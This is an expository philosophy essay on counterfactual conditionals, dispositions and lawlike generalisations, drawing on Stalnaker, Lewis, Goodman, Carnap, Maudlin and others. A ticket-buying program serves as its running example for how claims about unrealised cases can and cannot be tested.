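# Counterfactual claims about what a system would do, and how they can be tested

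## What is claimed when we say what a system would do

A counterfactual conditional is a statement of what would happen if some condition held, usually one that does not hold. "If this glass fell, it would break" is an example. The "if" part is called the antecedent, and the rest is called the consequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) lists causation, explanation, knowledge, freedom, rationality and harm among the concepts that philosophers have tried to analyse using counterfactuals. On the simplest analysis of causation, for instance, Suzy's throwing a rock caused a window to shatter because the window would not have shattered if she had not thrown it.

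The philosopher Robert Stalnaker pointed out in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) that many counterfactuals are contingent (their truth depends on how the world is) and so need evidence, but that an investigator can gather evidence only in the actual world. Such claims are also hard to refute, because a counterexample to "if A, then C" is a case where A holds and C does not, and there is no such case as long as A never holds. The same difficulty arises in economics, in studies of human behaviour and in the evaluation of AI models, wherever someone says what a person or a program would do under a condition that has not yet arisen.

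### A program that buys train tickets

Suppose a program buys train tickets. For each journey, it ranks the available tickets, stores the ranking and buys one. In all 300 recorded purchases, it bought the top-ranked ticket, but it has never ranked the sleeper train first. Someone looks at the record and says, "If it preferred the sleeper, it would buy it." Here "preferred" means "ranked first". The claim would be quite different if a preference were only a pattern of choices, as some economists hold.

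The remark could mean at least three things.

A claim about what a system would do could be a counterfactual about one case. Suppose the sleeper train was listed third last night and the program bought the day express. The claim is that if the sleeper had been listed first last night, the program would have bought it. This claim is about a single purchase that never took place.

It could also ascribe a disposition to the program. A disposition is a standing property that shows itself in a certain response under certain conditions. Sugar's solubility, for example, shows itself when the sugar dissolves in water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the conditions the stimulus and the response the manifestation. For this program, the stimulus is a ticket reaching the top of the ranking, and the manifestation is the program buying that ticket. If the program has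 this disposition, it has it even while idle.

Or the speaker may mean that in every purchase, the program buys the ticket it ranks first. This is a universal generalisation, so one purchase of a second-ranked ticket would make it false.

One of these claims can be true while another is false, though in ordinary cases they are true or false together and so are easy to confuse. Suppose the sleeper's operator asks at checkout for a passport number, which the program cannot supply. The generalisation is still true of all 300 recorded purchases, but the counterfactual about last night is false, because with the sleeper in first place the program would have stopped at the checkout. Conversely, if a server fault last March had made the program buy a second-ranked ticket, the generalisation would be false, but the claim about last night could still be true. A generalisation about purchases that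 took place supports a claim about one that did not only if it is lawlike, meaning that it may be extended to supposed cases as well as to unexamined ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether a program like the one with the passport problem is still disposed to buy what it ranks first. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way under a condition if and only if it would respond that way if the condition held. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis. The standard objection is that a fragile glass inside protective packing is disposed to break when struck, yet would not break if someone struck it now. The counterfactual can also be true when the disposition is missing. A styrofoam dish is not disposed to break when struck, but it would break if struck within earshot of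 a man who hates styrofoam, because he would hear the blow and come and tear the dish apart.

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck without packing. Their disagreement with the other side makes little difference to someone who wants to know what the ticket program would have done last night. Either the program is disposed to buy what it ranks first and something may block the purchase, or it is disposed only to buy what it ranks first when nothing blocks the purchase. In both cases, we need a further premise about interference to infer from the disposition what the program would have bought.

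### Why the material conditional will not do

Elementary logic has its own "if ... then", the material conditional, written A ⊃ C. It is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case. It is therefore equivalent to "not A, or C".

On this reading, the remark about the sleeper is true, because the sleeper was not first last night and a material conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent. But "if it preferred the sleeper, it would buy nothing" and "if it preferred the sleeper, it would buy a day return to Leeds" are then true for the same reason, and the speaker meant to rule both out.

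Stalnaker makes the point with an item from a true-or-false opinion survey from the time of the Vietnam War, "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." On the material reading, a respondent who is sure that China will stay out has enough reason to tick "true". Nobody reasons like that, and Stalnaker concludes that a false antecedent is never enough to justify a conditional. Knowing whether the consequent is true as well does not help. A baseball fan can know whether Willie Mays played in the American League and whether he hit four hundred without knowing whether he would have hit four hundred if he had played there.

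Early attempts to define dispositions had the same fault. If "soluble" meant "if put into water, it dissolves", with the material "if", then a stone that never went near water would count as soluble. Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a scientific language built from observation terms and elementary logic, proposed a more careful rule: if a thing is put into water, then it is soluble just in case it dissolves. Under this rule, the stone no longer counts as soluble. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the rule doesn't determine whether a thing that stays dry is soluble, which was the question people wanted to settle.

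Requiring a connection between A and C does not repair the material conditional, because "if A, then C" can be true even when A would neither bring C about nor logically imply it. Stalnaker gives the example of a respondent who thinks that the United States will use nuclear weapons whatever China does. Given that belief, the respondent is right to tick "true", despite seeing no connection between the two events. Similarly, in the case of the ticket program, "If it preferred the sleeper, it would still pay with the company card" may well be true, though the ranking has nothing to do with the card.

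### The nearest situation in which the antecedent holds

Stalnaker's own proposal starts from a suggestion by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey about how to decide whether to believe a conditional. Add the antecedent to your beliefs as a supposition, make whatever changes you need to keep the beliefs consistent, and see whether the consequent then comes out true. That is a recipe for belief. To turn it into a condition for truth, Stalnaker replaces the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been. "If A, then C" is true when C is true in a world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. In symbols, with > for this conditional, w for the actual world and f(A, w) for the world so selected:

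A > C is true in w just in case C is true in f(A, w).

The counterfactual about the ticket program is true if the program buys the sleeper in a situation where the sleeper was first last night and as much as possible of the rest is the same, including the code, the payment card and the operator's checkout form. "It would buy nothing" is then false, so the two claims are no longer both true.

David Lewis takes a very similar view in *Counterfactuals* (2013, first published in 1973). His example is "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", which means roughly that kangaroos topple over in any possible state of affairs where they have no tails and which otherwise resembles ours as much as their lack of tails allows.

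Lewis and Stalnaker part over ties. Stalnaker's condition selects one nearest world. Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, finds it implausible that there is always exactly one, and asks what would be the case if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Perhaps both would be French, perhaps both Italian, and there may be nothing to make one of these closer to the facts than the other. Lewis therefore looks at all the nearest worlds and counts the counterfactual as true only if the consequent holds in every one. (He goes on to allow for cases where there are nearer and nearer worlds without end, a refinement that does not matter here.)

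Ties matter for a program with some randomness in it. Suppose two sleeper trains leave tonight, at 21:10 and 22:30, and the program would choose between them by a random draw. On Lewis's theory, it is false that the program would buy the 21:10 if it preferred the sleeper, and also false that it would buy the 22:30, but true that it would buy one or the other. Stalnaker's 1968 theory has a single selected world, so one of the first two claims must be true. Denying that the program would buy the 21:10 therefore commits a person to saying that it would not buy it on Stalnaker's theory, but only that it might not on Lewis's.

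On both accounts, adding a condition to the antecedent can make a true counterfactual false. This match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone soaked it in water overnight and then struck it. The program would buy the sleeper if it preferred the sleeper, but not if the card had also expired. A rival view, the strict analysis, requires the consequent to hold in every antecedent-world within a range set by the conversation, and attributes the apparent change in truth value to a change in that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the debate as open. Some strict theorists use similarity to determine which worlds are in the range, so they must also explain which similarities count.

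Similarity between worlds is the least settled part of Lewis's theory. Quine's example is Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. One can say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or the weapons he knew. Lewis accepts this vagueness. He argues that counterfactuals and similarity are both vague, and that an analysis can explain counterfactuals in terms of similarity without making either precise.

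### Circumstances and states

What to hold fixed depends a good deal on whether the antecedent describes the system's circumstances ("if it were offered the sleeper at half price") or a state of the system itself ("if it preferred the sleeper").

In Stalnaker's example of an unrealised possibility, which is of the first kind, someone wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. He imagines a situation with the same history up to yesterday and the same boss, with the same habits and dispositions. The main difference is that he makes the request. He can therefore use facts about the real boss as evidence, such as how she responded to a similar request from someone else or what her secretary says about her mood that day, though they do not settle the answer.

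An antecedent about a system's state supposes a change in the system itself. Philosophers use such antecedents constantly, as when they analyse ability in terms of what a person would do if he or she tried, or discuss free choice in terms of what a person could have done if he or she had wanted to. But supposing one change requires supposing others. Lewis considers a world that differs from ours only in that Caesar did not cross the Rubicon, and asks whether Caesar's ambitions, the regularities of his character and the psychological laws that his decision exemplified are the same there. They cannot all be the same, so someone who supposes a different decision has to give up something else about the man or his situation.

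The same thing happens with the program, though it is simpler than Caesar. The sleeper could have reached first place because its fare fell, because an engineer gave more weight to overnight travel, or because somebody edited the stored ranking by hand. A fare cut leaves the code unchanged, but an engineer who changes the weights might also install a new version of the program with a different purchasing routine. On the Stalnaker and Lewis condition, the change of routine is gratuitous, so in the nearest situations the ranking is different and the routine that acts on it is the same. The ranking can change without the routine changing because they are separate parts of the program. If "it prefers the sleeper" meant only "it tends to buy the sleeper", a change in the preference would be a change in the behaviour that the speaker set out to predict.

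### When the antecedent is true

Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. The standard example comes from *A Note on Subjunctive and Counter Factual Conditionals* (Anderson, 1951). A doctor examines Jones, who is sick, and says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The remark is a reason to think that Jones took arsenic, and does not imply that he didn't.

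Lewis grants that English speakers normally use a counterfactual only when they think its antecedent is false, but he sees no reason why being mistaken about this should make the statement false or leave it without a truth value. In Stalnaker's theory, if A is true, the selected world is the actual one, because no world is more like the actual world than itself. The counterfactual A > C is then true if C is true and false if C is false. So the counterfactual and the material conditional can differ in truth value only when the antecedent is false.

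Suppose a fare cut had put the sleeper in first place an hour before someone made the remark about it, and that person didn't know. The remark would then have been about a real purchase, and the record would show whether the remark was right.

An actual case of a conditional is one that occurs and in which the antecedent holds, so that someone can look for the consequent. A falsifying case is an actual case in which the consequent fails. In a test, someone examines an actual case that could turn out to be a falsifying one, first establishing that the antecedent holds and then finding out whether the consequent does.

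In all 300 recorded purchases, the program ranked a ticket first, so any of them could have falsified "if the program ranks a ticket first, it buys that ticket". None did. The record doesn't falsify "if it ranked the sleeper first, it would buy the sleeper" either, but it contains no case in which the program ranked the sleeper first.

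## How a generalisation supports a claim about an unrealised case

The program has never ranked the sleeper first, so someone who says that it would have bought the sleeper last night has to argue from its purchases of other tickets. The argument runs like this:

1. Whenever the program ranks a ticket first, has a valid card and meets a checkout form that asks only for details it has, it buys that ticket.
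2. Suppose that it had ranked the sleeper first last night.
3. Last night its card was valid, and the sleeper operator's form asked only for details it had.
4. So it would have bought the sleeper.

Line 1 is a generalisation, and the 300 recorded purchases are the evidence for it. Line 2 supplies the antecedent, and line 3 gives background facts about last night.

Nelson Goodman treated counterfactuals as resting on arguments of this form in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals* (1947). On his analysis, a counterfactual is true if its antecedent, together with suitable true statements about the circumstances, leads by a law to its consequent. One of his examples is a piece of butter that nobody heated. An analysis should make it true that the butter would have melted if it had been heated to 150°F, and false that it would not have melted. To get that result, Goodman had to say which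 true statements are suitable and which generalisations count as laws, and he found both questions hard.

### Which background facts to keep

Goodman's best-known example is a dry, well-made match that has enough oxygen around it and that no one has ever scratched. Matches like that light when someone scratches them, so we infer that this one would have lit if someone had scratched it. But as Chateaubriand (2011) sets out, the same generalisation implies that a well-made match that does not light when scratched is not dry. This match is well made and did not light, so by the same pattern of argument, it would not have been dry if someone had scratched it.

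The trick works on the ticket program too. Line 1 implies that if the program ranks a ticket first and can fill in the form but doesn't buy the ticket, its card is not valid. Last night it could fill in the form but did not buy the sleeper. Therefore, if it had ranked the sleeper first, its card would have been invalid. The premises about last night are true, and the generalisation is the one we started with.

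We might require the background facts to be logically compatible with the antecedent, which would rule out some bad arguments. Suppose again that there are two sleepers, at 21:10 and 22:30, and that the antecedent is "the program ranked a sleeper first". In fact, the program did not rank the 21:10 first, and it did not rank the 22:30 first. Each fact is compatible with the antecedent, but the two together are not, so we cannot keep both. This requirement doesn't help with the match, though, because there is no contradiction in someone scratching a match and the match failing to light.

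Goodman therefore required more than compatibility. "The match did not light" is true, but it would not have been true if someone had scratched the match, so he concluded that we may not keep such a fact. In his terms, a statement S is cotenable with an antecedent A if it is false that S would not be true if A were. This definition itself contains a counterfactual. To find out whether one counterfactual is true, we need to know which facts are cotenable with its antecedent, and that depends on whether other counterfactuals are true. Chateaubriand calls the definition obviously circular, and Goodman saw the problem but had no solution.

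One solution is to use the order of events. Tim Maudlin's essay *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, written in 1989, gives a three-step recipe. We choose a moment shortly before the events in question, change the state of the world at that moment as the antecedent requires while leaving everything else alone, and then let the laws of nature determine what happens next. To find out what would have happened if the Hiroshima bomb had contained titanium, for example, we take the moment of its release, replace the uranium with titanium, and use the laws to work out that the bomb does not explode. For the match, we add the scratch and work forward. We keep the match's dryness because it is part of the earlier state, but not its failure to light, which comes later.

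Context determines which moment the recipe starts from and what change we make. In one of Maudlin's examples, a meteor kills Tom, who is standing two metres north of Sue. Sue would clearly have died if she had been standing two metres further north. But if Tom is a politician and a sniper shoots him, the same claim is hazy. The bullet hits Sue if we move her after the shot, but if we move her before it, the sniper sees that he is not aiming at Tom and adjusts. Similarly, suppose the ticket program sorts its list again just before paying. If we move the sleeper to the top of the list before that final sort, the program moves it back to third place, but if we move it afterwards, the program buys it.

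The wording of an antecedent can also affect what we change. "If the sleeper had scored as high as the day express" tells us to raise the sleeper's score, and the two trains then tie for first place. "If the day express had scored as low as the sleeper" tells us to lower the express, which leaves the ticket in second place at the top of the list. In both cases the two trains have equal scores, but the program would buy different tickets. (Maudlin makes the point with the weights of Laurel and Hardy, and credits it to Goodman.)

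Maudlin's recipe changes the state without asking how the changed state could have come about, which avoids a problem that Handfield illustrates in *Counterlegals and Necessary Laws*. A man says that he would cook a steak tonight if there were one in his fridge. He goes to the butcher only on Tuesdays, and today is Monday. If he had bought a steak last Tuesday, he would have eaten it by now. So a history that puts a steak in his fridge today has to differ from the actual one at some earlier point, and if the laws are deterministic, the differences go back to the origin of the cosmos.

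This answers Goodman's first question for ordinary cases, though we still have to use some judgement about what to change. But it assumes that we already know which generalisations are laws.

### Which generalisations to use

Goodman's second question was about examples like the coins in his pocket. Even if everything in his pocket on VE Day was silver, we cannot infer that a certain copper penny would have been silver if it had been in his pocket that day. Similarly, in Handfield's example, every philosopher in a seminar room is wearing spectacles, but that does not support the claim that another philosopher would be wearing them if she were in the room.

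The program's record contains generalisations of this sort too. Suppose every ticket the program ranked first in the 300 purchases was for a day train. This generalisation has as many instances and as few exceptions as "the program buys the ticket it ranks first". But nobody would infer from it that the sleeper would have run by day if the program had ranked it first.

Goodman thought the two generalisations differ in how people come to accept them. Someone can justifiably accept the one about day trains only after reading all 300 entries. But after perhaps fifty purchases, an observer could accept that the program buys what it ranks first and use this to predict the next 250. For Goodman, a generalisation is lawlike if people can accept it without having checked any particular instance, and a law is a lawlike generalisation that is true. He thought we call a statement a law because we use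 it for prediction, not the other way round.

We still need to know which generalisations we are entitled to use for prediction. Consider the rule "the program buys the ticket it ranks first if that ticket is for a day train, and otherwise buys nothing". All 300 purchases fit this rule as well as they fit the simpler one, but it gives the opposite answer about the sleeper. In a famous example of the same kind, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" lead to different predictions about the rest.

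Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, or words with the same extension, to make predictions far more often. This describes our habits of prediction well enough, but it is a weak reason to trust them about a particular program, because the history of our vocabulary has no influence on the program's code. A better reason to prefer the simple rule would be that the purchasing routine receives only a ticket number and never reads the departure time. An engineer could check this. But this reason also depends on generalisations about how computers execute code. Goodman's question applies to those too, although we have much more evidence for them.

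Goodman thought that dispositions raise the same problem. We have seen some things bend under pressure, and we call others flexible although nobody has pressed them. He held that we do this by projecting from the examined cases to the unexamined ones, based on something that is actually true of both. To work out what an untested thing would do, we then need to know which actual features are a good guide to behaviour.

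### The match that never went into water

Rudolf Carnap had come close to this problem a decade earlier. In a definition of "soluble", let W(x, t) mean that x is put into water at time t, D(x, t) that x dissolves at t, and S(x) that x is soluble in water. The obvious definition is then

S(x) ≡ for every t, W(x, t) ⊃ D(x, t),

where ≡ means "if and only if". Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning*, tries this on a wooden match that he burnt completely the day before. The match never went into water and now never can, so, like a stone that stays dry, it counts as soluble. But it was made of wood, and Carnap says that he can rightly assert that it was not soluble.

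The more careful rule that he put in its place, on which a thing put into water is soluble just in case it dissolves, is what he calls a reduction sentence. In symbols:

For every x and t, W(x, t) ⊃ (S(x) ≡ D(x, t)).

Since nobody put the match into water, Carnap's formula implies neither that it was soluble nor that it was insoluble. Anthony, in *Dispositions and modals*, finds this result less bad than the first but still bad. If we know that a vase is fragile, we know something about what would happen if someone hit it, even if we don't know whether anyone has, and Carnap's formula leaves out what would happen.

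Yet Carnap was sure about the match because it was made of wood. We can fill in the rest of the argument. People have put many other pieces of wood into water, and none dissolved. By the reduction sentence, none of those pieces was soluble. We generalise that no wood is soluble in water. The match was wood, so it was not soluble. The tests on other pieces settle the matter as far as evidence can, even though nobody tested the match or ever will.

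The general claim about wood could still be refuted. Carnap points out that further positive instances of a universal statement confirm it more strongly but never completely, while one negative instance shows that it is false. He also shows that adding a second criterion for a term introduces a factual claim. The reduction sentence on its own is a convention for using the word "soluble", and no observation could conflict with it. But if we add the rule that wood is insoluble, the two together imply that no piece of wood will dissolve when put into water, which could turn out to be false. Similarly, physicists who measure an electric current both by the movement of a magnetic needle and by the amount of silver the current separates from a solution are committed to the claim that the two results agree.

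### Kinds and causal powers

The argument about the match depends on treating the match as a member of a kind. W. V. Quine suggested that something that never touches water can still be soluble because it belongs to the same kind as things that do dissolve at some time. In *Natural kinds and dispositions*, van Rooij and Schulz (2019) develop this idea, proposing that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it belongs to a natural kind whose members respond that way because of a causal connection between the kind and the response. For example, a mushroom that nobody has eaten is edible because it is a chanterelle and people don't die from eating chanterelles.

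They do not require every member of the kind to respond. "Birds fly" is true despite penguins, and "lions have manes" is true although only adult males have them. What matters is a comparison with other kinds. Let P(m | k) be the probability that a member of the kind k shows the response m, and P(m | not-k) the probability for members of the alternative kinds. Van Rooij and Schulz use the measure

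[P(m | k) − P(m | not-k)] / [1 − P(m | not-k)].

If 95% of things of one kind dissolve and 50% of other things do, the difference is 0.45. Dividing this by the denominator, 0.5, gives a measure of 0.9. Because of the denominator, a kind whose members always respond gets the maximum score of 1, even if 90% of other things respond too.

A difference in frequencies could have a cause other than a disposition. If a sorcerer makes John smoke whenever he is nervous, John may have no disposition to smoke when nervous. Van Rooij and Schulz therefore say that the disposition depends on a causal power: the probability that something that neither belongs to the kind nor shows the response would show the response if it did belong to the kind. They show that this probability equals the measure above if kind and response have no common cause and belonging to the kind never prevents the response. Under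 these assumptions, researchers can estimate the power from records of actual cases, without running an experiment.

This analysis takes causal relations as given and uses them to explain how actual frequencies can be evidence about an untested thing. It does not explain counterfactuals in non-counterfactual terms, because the definition of a causal power contains a "would".

The ticket program does not belong to a natural kind, as a chanterelle does, and even natural kinds can be too varied to be useful. A particular St Bernard may be dangerous even though most are not. Van Rooij and Schulz suggest comparing the individual in such cases with a group of things that resemble it very closely. For the ticket program, an obvious group is other copies running the same code with the same settings. If some of those copies have ranked the sleeper first and bought it, their purchases are evidence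 about this copy, just as other pieces of wood were evidence about the match.

### Why a law supports counterfactuals

J. L. Mackie answered in terms of evidence in *Counterfactuals and Causal Laws* (1962), where he treated a counterfactual as a condensed argument from a supposition. Our evidence that butter melts at 150°F comes from pieces that people have heated. When we suppose that someone had heated this piece too, we still have that evidence, and it supports a conclusion about this piece just as it would about the next one we heat. We believe that everything in Goodman's pocket was silver because someone looked at each coin in it. That evidence doesn't cover a penny that we merely suppose was there, so under that supposition we no longer have a reason to believe that everything in the pocket was silver.

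This explains why a lawlike generalisation is useful for both predictions and counterfactuals, without treating a law as more than a regularity. One objection is that induction to counterfactual cases needs assumptions that other induction does not. William Todd argues this in *Counterfactual Conditionals and the Presuppositions of Induction* (1964), and he distinguishes the problem from Hume's problem of what justifies induction at all.

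A different objection comes from an example that Maudlin uses for another purpose. In a world where every coin toss is pure chance but happens to come up heads, the inhabitants would reasonably believe it is a law that tossed coins land heads. On Mackie's account, their evidence carries over to a coin that nobody tossed, so they may conclude that it would have landed heads if tossed. Yet it might just as well have landed tails. Mackie can reply that he was explaining when people are entitled to assert a counterfactual, and that these people are entitled but unlucky. That reply is fair if a counterfactual is only a condensed argument, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks the claim about the coin was false all along.

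In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle compared a law to a season ticket for inferences, which allows its holder to go from one statement of fact ("this sugar is in water") to another ("this sugar is dissolving"). Ascribing a disposition to a particular thing gives a similar permission, restricted to that thing. Ryle was right about how people use line 1 in the argument about the sleeper. They use it to infer a purchase from a supposed ranking, not as one more fact about last night. But if the program fails to buy a ticket that it ranked first, we withdraw the permission because the generalisation turned out to be false. The generalisation must therefore have described the program's behaviour as well as licensing inferences about it. Ryle accepted that laws are true or false, though not in the same way as statements of particular fact, and his account leaves it unclear what makes a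 permission to infer a good one.

Other philosophers answer that a law is more than a regularity. David Armstrong holds that it is a law that Fs are Gs if being F necessitates being G, where necessitation is a relation between the two properties. Maudlin takes laws as basic and doesn't try to analyse them. On either view, whatever made the examined butter melt would also have acted on the unheated butter if someone had heated it, which is the connection we want between examined and unrealised cases. Bas van Fraassen objects that nothing in Armstrong's account guarantees that a relation between properties produces a regularity among the things that have them. Maudlin adds that we understand necessitation no better than we understand laws. He admits that, on his own view, two worlds could look exactly alike and have different laws, so we might not be able to work out which laws hold even from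 a complete record of events.

David Lewis tried to avoid that drawback. He held that the laws are the regularities that appear in all the true theories that best combine simplicity and information. Maudlin objects that a regularity can be simple and informative but still accidental. For example, Newton's theory allows a universe in which every star belongs to a binary system just because of how matter was initially arranged, and astronomers would not call this regularity a law.

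This disagreement matters little for the ticket program, because its purchasing rule is not a fundamental law on anyone's view and has exceptions, such as when the server fails. Maudlin compares such rules to the observation that some plants grow towards the light, which botanists accept even though a plant will not do so if a nuclear explosion occurs nearby. On Mackie's account, we should ask whether the evidence for the rule extends to the sleeper, and this is the question that matters in practice.

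### What 300 purchases are evidence for

The program made no exceptions in 300 purchases, but a program that makes exceptions occasionally could also have a clean record. Suppose that each purchase has the same probability p of being an exception, independently of the others. The probability of 300 purchases without an exception is then (1 − p)^300. If p is 2%, this is about 0.2%, so a clean record would be very surprising. If p is 0.5%, it is about 22%, which is not surprising at all. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which a clean record would have a probability of 5%:

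(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

So we can rule out exception rates above about 1% at the usual level of confidence. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.)

The bound applies only to purchases from the same population as the 300, and the sleeper was not ranked first in any of those. Suppose that in the long run the program ranks the sleeper first for one journey in 500 and fails to buy it every time. The overall exception rate would be 0.2%, well below the bound, and the program would have about a 55% chance of a clean record over 300 purchases. Because the record contains no cases in which the sleeper ranked first, it cannot rule out even a 100% failure rate in such cases.

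The 300 purchases are good evidence about the sleeper if it doesn't differ from the earlier tickets in a way that affects the purchase. The date and destination varied across those purchases without making a difference, so a new date or destination is little cause for concern. A form that requires a passport number is more concerning if none of the earlier forms did. To find out whether such a difference matters, someone could look for purchases that share the sleeper's unusual features, such as other tickets from the same operator or tickets that require a choice of berth, or read the code to see whether the routine handles night trains separately. If the difference does matter, another thousand purchases of day tickets would hardly help.

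The claim about last night also needs line 3, because it is about what the program would have done with last night's card and form. We need similar assumptions about the circumstances to predict what the program will do the next time the sleeper comes first, but we can wait and see whether that prediction comes true.

### Systems that act partly by chance

So far we have assumed that there is a definite answer to what the program would have done. Suppose instead that on each purchase it has a one in a hundred chance of buying a ticket picked at random from lower down the list. Would it have bought the sleeper last night if it had ranked the sleeper first?

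In *Most Counterfactuals Are False*, Alan Hájek argues that such claims are strictly false. It is false that a fair coin would have landed heads if I had tossed it, because it might have landed tails. The same holds for a coin weighted to have a 99% chance of landing heads. Hájek points out that on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, almost everything involves some chance. If I let go of a plate, there is a minute chance that it will fly off sideways, so it is strictly false that the plate would fall if I let go of it. It is true only that it would very probably fall. By this argument, the defensible claim about the program is that if it had ranked the sleeper first, it would have had about a 99% chance of buying it.

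Not everyone accepts that the plain claim is false. Lewis argued that a world in which a plate does something so remarkable is less like ours than one in which it falls, so we may ignore that world when we ask what would have happened. His argument may work for the plate, but it doesn't work for the program, because a one-in-a-hundred event is unremarkable in a system designed to produce it. The physicist and philosopher Michael Redhead holds that a counterfactual is neither true nor false if the laws allow its consequent to come out either way.

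Maudlin discusses an awkward result of Redhead's view. Suppose a random coin toss lands heads. Most people want to say that it would still have landed heads if I had raised my arm a moment earlier, because my arm has no influence on the coin. Redhead cannot say this, because the laws allow either result after the change. Maudlin proposes that we keep the actual result of a random process unless the supposed change would have affected that process. Suppose the program drew its random number last night, before it looked at the ranking, and the number meant "buy the ticket at the top". On Maudlin's proposal we keep that number, so the program would have bought the sleeper. If it draws a new number after ranking the tickets, by a process that depends on the ranking, we cannot keep last night's number and can again only make a claim about probability.

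One exception refutes the claim that the program always buys what it ranks first, but not the claim that it does so with a probability of 99%. If the 99% figure were right and the program later ranked the sleeper first on ten occasions, there would be nearly a 10% chance of at least one failure to buy it. Two or more failures would be much better evidence against the 99% figure, because they would occur in fewer than one in 200 sets of ten.

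## Why an unrealised case cannot test a generalisation

If the program ranks the sleeper first on ten later occasions and fails to buy it on two of them, those failures count against the rule because they took place. People sometimes try to use last night in the same way. "Even if it had ranked the sleeper first, it wouldn't have bought it," someone says, "so it isn't true that it buys whatever it ranks first." The difficulty is how the speaker could know what the program would have done. The argument against using last night as a test has six premises and a conclusion:

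1. To refute a generalisation of the form "whenever A, C", someone has to find a case in which A holds and C fails.
2. In an unrealised case, A does not hold.
3. So nobody can observe whether C follows A in that case, and anyone who wants a verdict on what would have happened has to infer it.
4. The inference needs a generalisation that connects A with C, which is either the one under test or a rival to it.
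5. If it is the one under test, the verdict is bound to agree with it, so it would be circular to count the verdict as evidence.
6. If it is a rival, the verdict is only as good as the evidence for the rival. That evidence comes from actual cases, and it counts against the generalisation under test whether or not anyone thinks about the unrealised case.
7. Therefore an unrealised case cannot test a generalisation.

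Under the simple rule, the program buys whatever it ranks first; under the day-train rule, it does so only for day trains. The rules give different predictions about the sleeper, but last night's purchase of the day express fits both. If an engineer finds a line of code that cancels any order for a night train, that line is a good reason to reject the simple rule as a guide to the sleeper. It would be just as good a reason if nobody had asked what the program would have done last night.

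An observer who counted the verdict as evidence could become certain of a rule without learning anything. Suppose that after reading the 300 purchases, she gives the simple rule a probability of 90% and the day-train rule 10%. Her probability that the program would have bought the sleeper last night is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which she derived from her confidence in the simple rule. If she now treated "it would have bought the sleeper" as another observation, Bayes's theorem would raise her probability for the simple rule from 90% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0), or 100%. The same calculation would be legitimate if the program really did buy a sleeper tomorrow.

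### Two objections from logic

A lawlike generalisation supports counterfactuals, so if the corresponding counterfactual is false, the generalisation isn't a law, even if it has no actual exceptions. This is why we deny that it was a law that all the coins in Goodman's pocket were silver. The counterfactual is a step in that reasoning, but the evidence comes from actual coins. We know that a copper penny would have stayed copper in his pocket only because people have put a great many copper coins into pockets and none of them changed.

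The other objection is that last night was a positive instance of the simple rule. "Whenever the program ranks the sleeper first, it buys it" is logically equivalent to "whenever the program does not buy the sleeper, it has not ranked it first", and last night the program neither bought the sleeper nor ranked it first. (This is the paradox of the ravens, in which a white shoe counts as an instance of "all ravens are black".) The objection has some force. An auditor who checked the nights on which the program bought no sleeper, without knowing the rankings in advance, might find one on which the sleeper had come first. That search could refute the rule, so finding no such night gives the rule some support.

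But this support does not help answer the original question of what the program would have done last night. That depends on whether the simple rule or the day-train rule is right. If the sleeper never came first, the auditor finds no exception to either rule, so her search does not change their relative probabilities.

### Imagined counterexamples

Philosophers nonetheless often refute general claims with imagined cases. Many held that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls devastating. In a familiar case of this type, a woman glances at a station clock and believes that it is three o'clock. It is three o'clock, and she has good reason to trust the clock, but it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most people judge that she doesn't know the time, although her belief is true and justified,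 and the case counts against the definition whether or not it ever happened.

Gettier attacked a claim about what knowledge is. That claim covers every possible case, so one possible case is enough to refute it. The description of the woman includes everything we need to judge, from our grasp of the concept, whether her belief is knowledge. By contrast, "The program ranked the sleeper first last night" leaves open whether the program bought the sleeper, and we can't settle that from our grasp of the concept of ranking. We could add that the program bought nothing. That case is possible, but it shows only that the simple rule is not a necessary truth, and nobody claimed that it was.

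The Encyclopedia also reports that Timothy Williamson argues for a single account of how we know counterfactuals and how we learn from thought experiments. On this account, the judgement about the clock might itself be the counterfactual that if someone were in that position, she would have a justified true belief without knowledge. But we can make this judgement without predicting how anyone or anything would behave, whereas in the case of the sleeper we have to make such a prediction.

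Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies is harder to deal with, because it concerns the physical world. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a light musket ball to a heavy cannon ball. The pair weighs more than the cannon ball alone, so it should fall faster. But the musket ball should also slow the cannon ball down, so the pair should fall more slowly. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher James Robert Brown argues that this contradiction refutes Aristotle's theory and makes it obvious that all bodies fall at the same speed.

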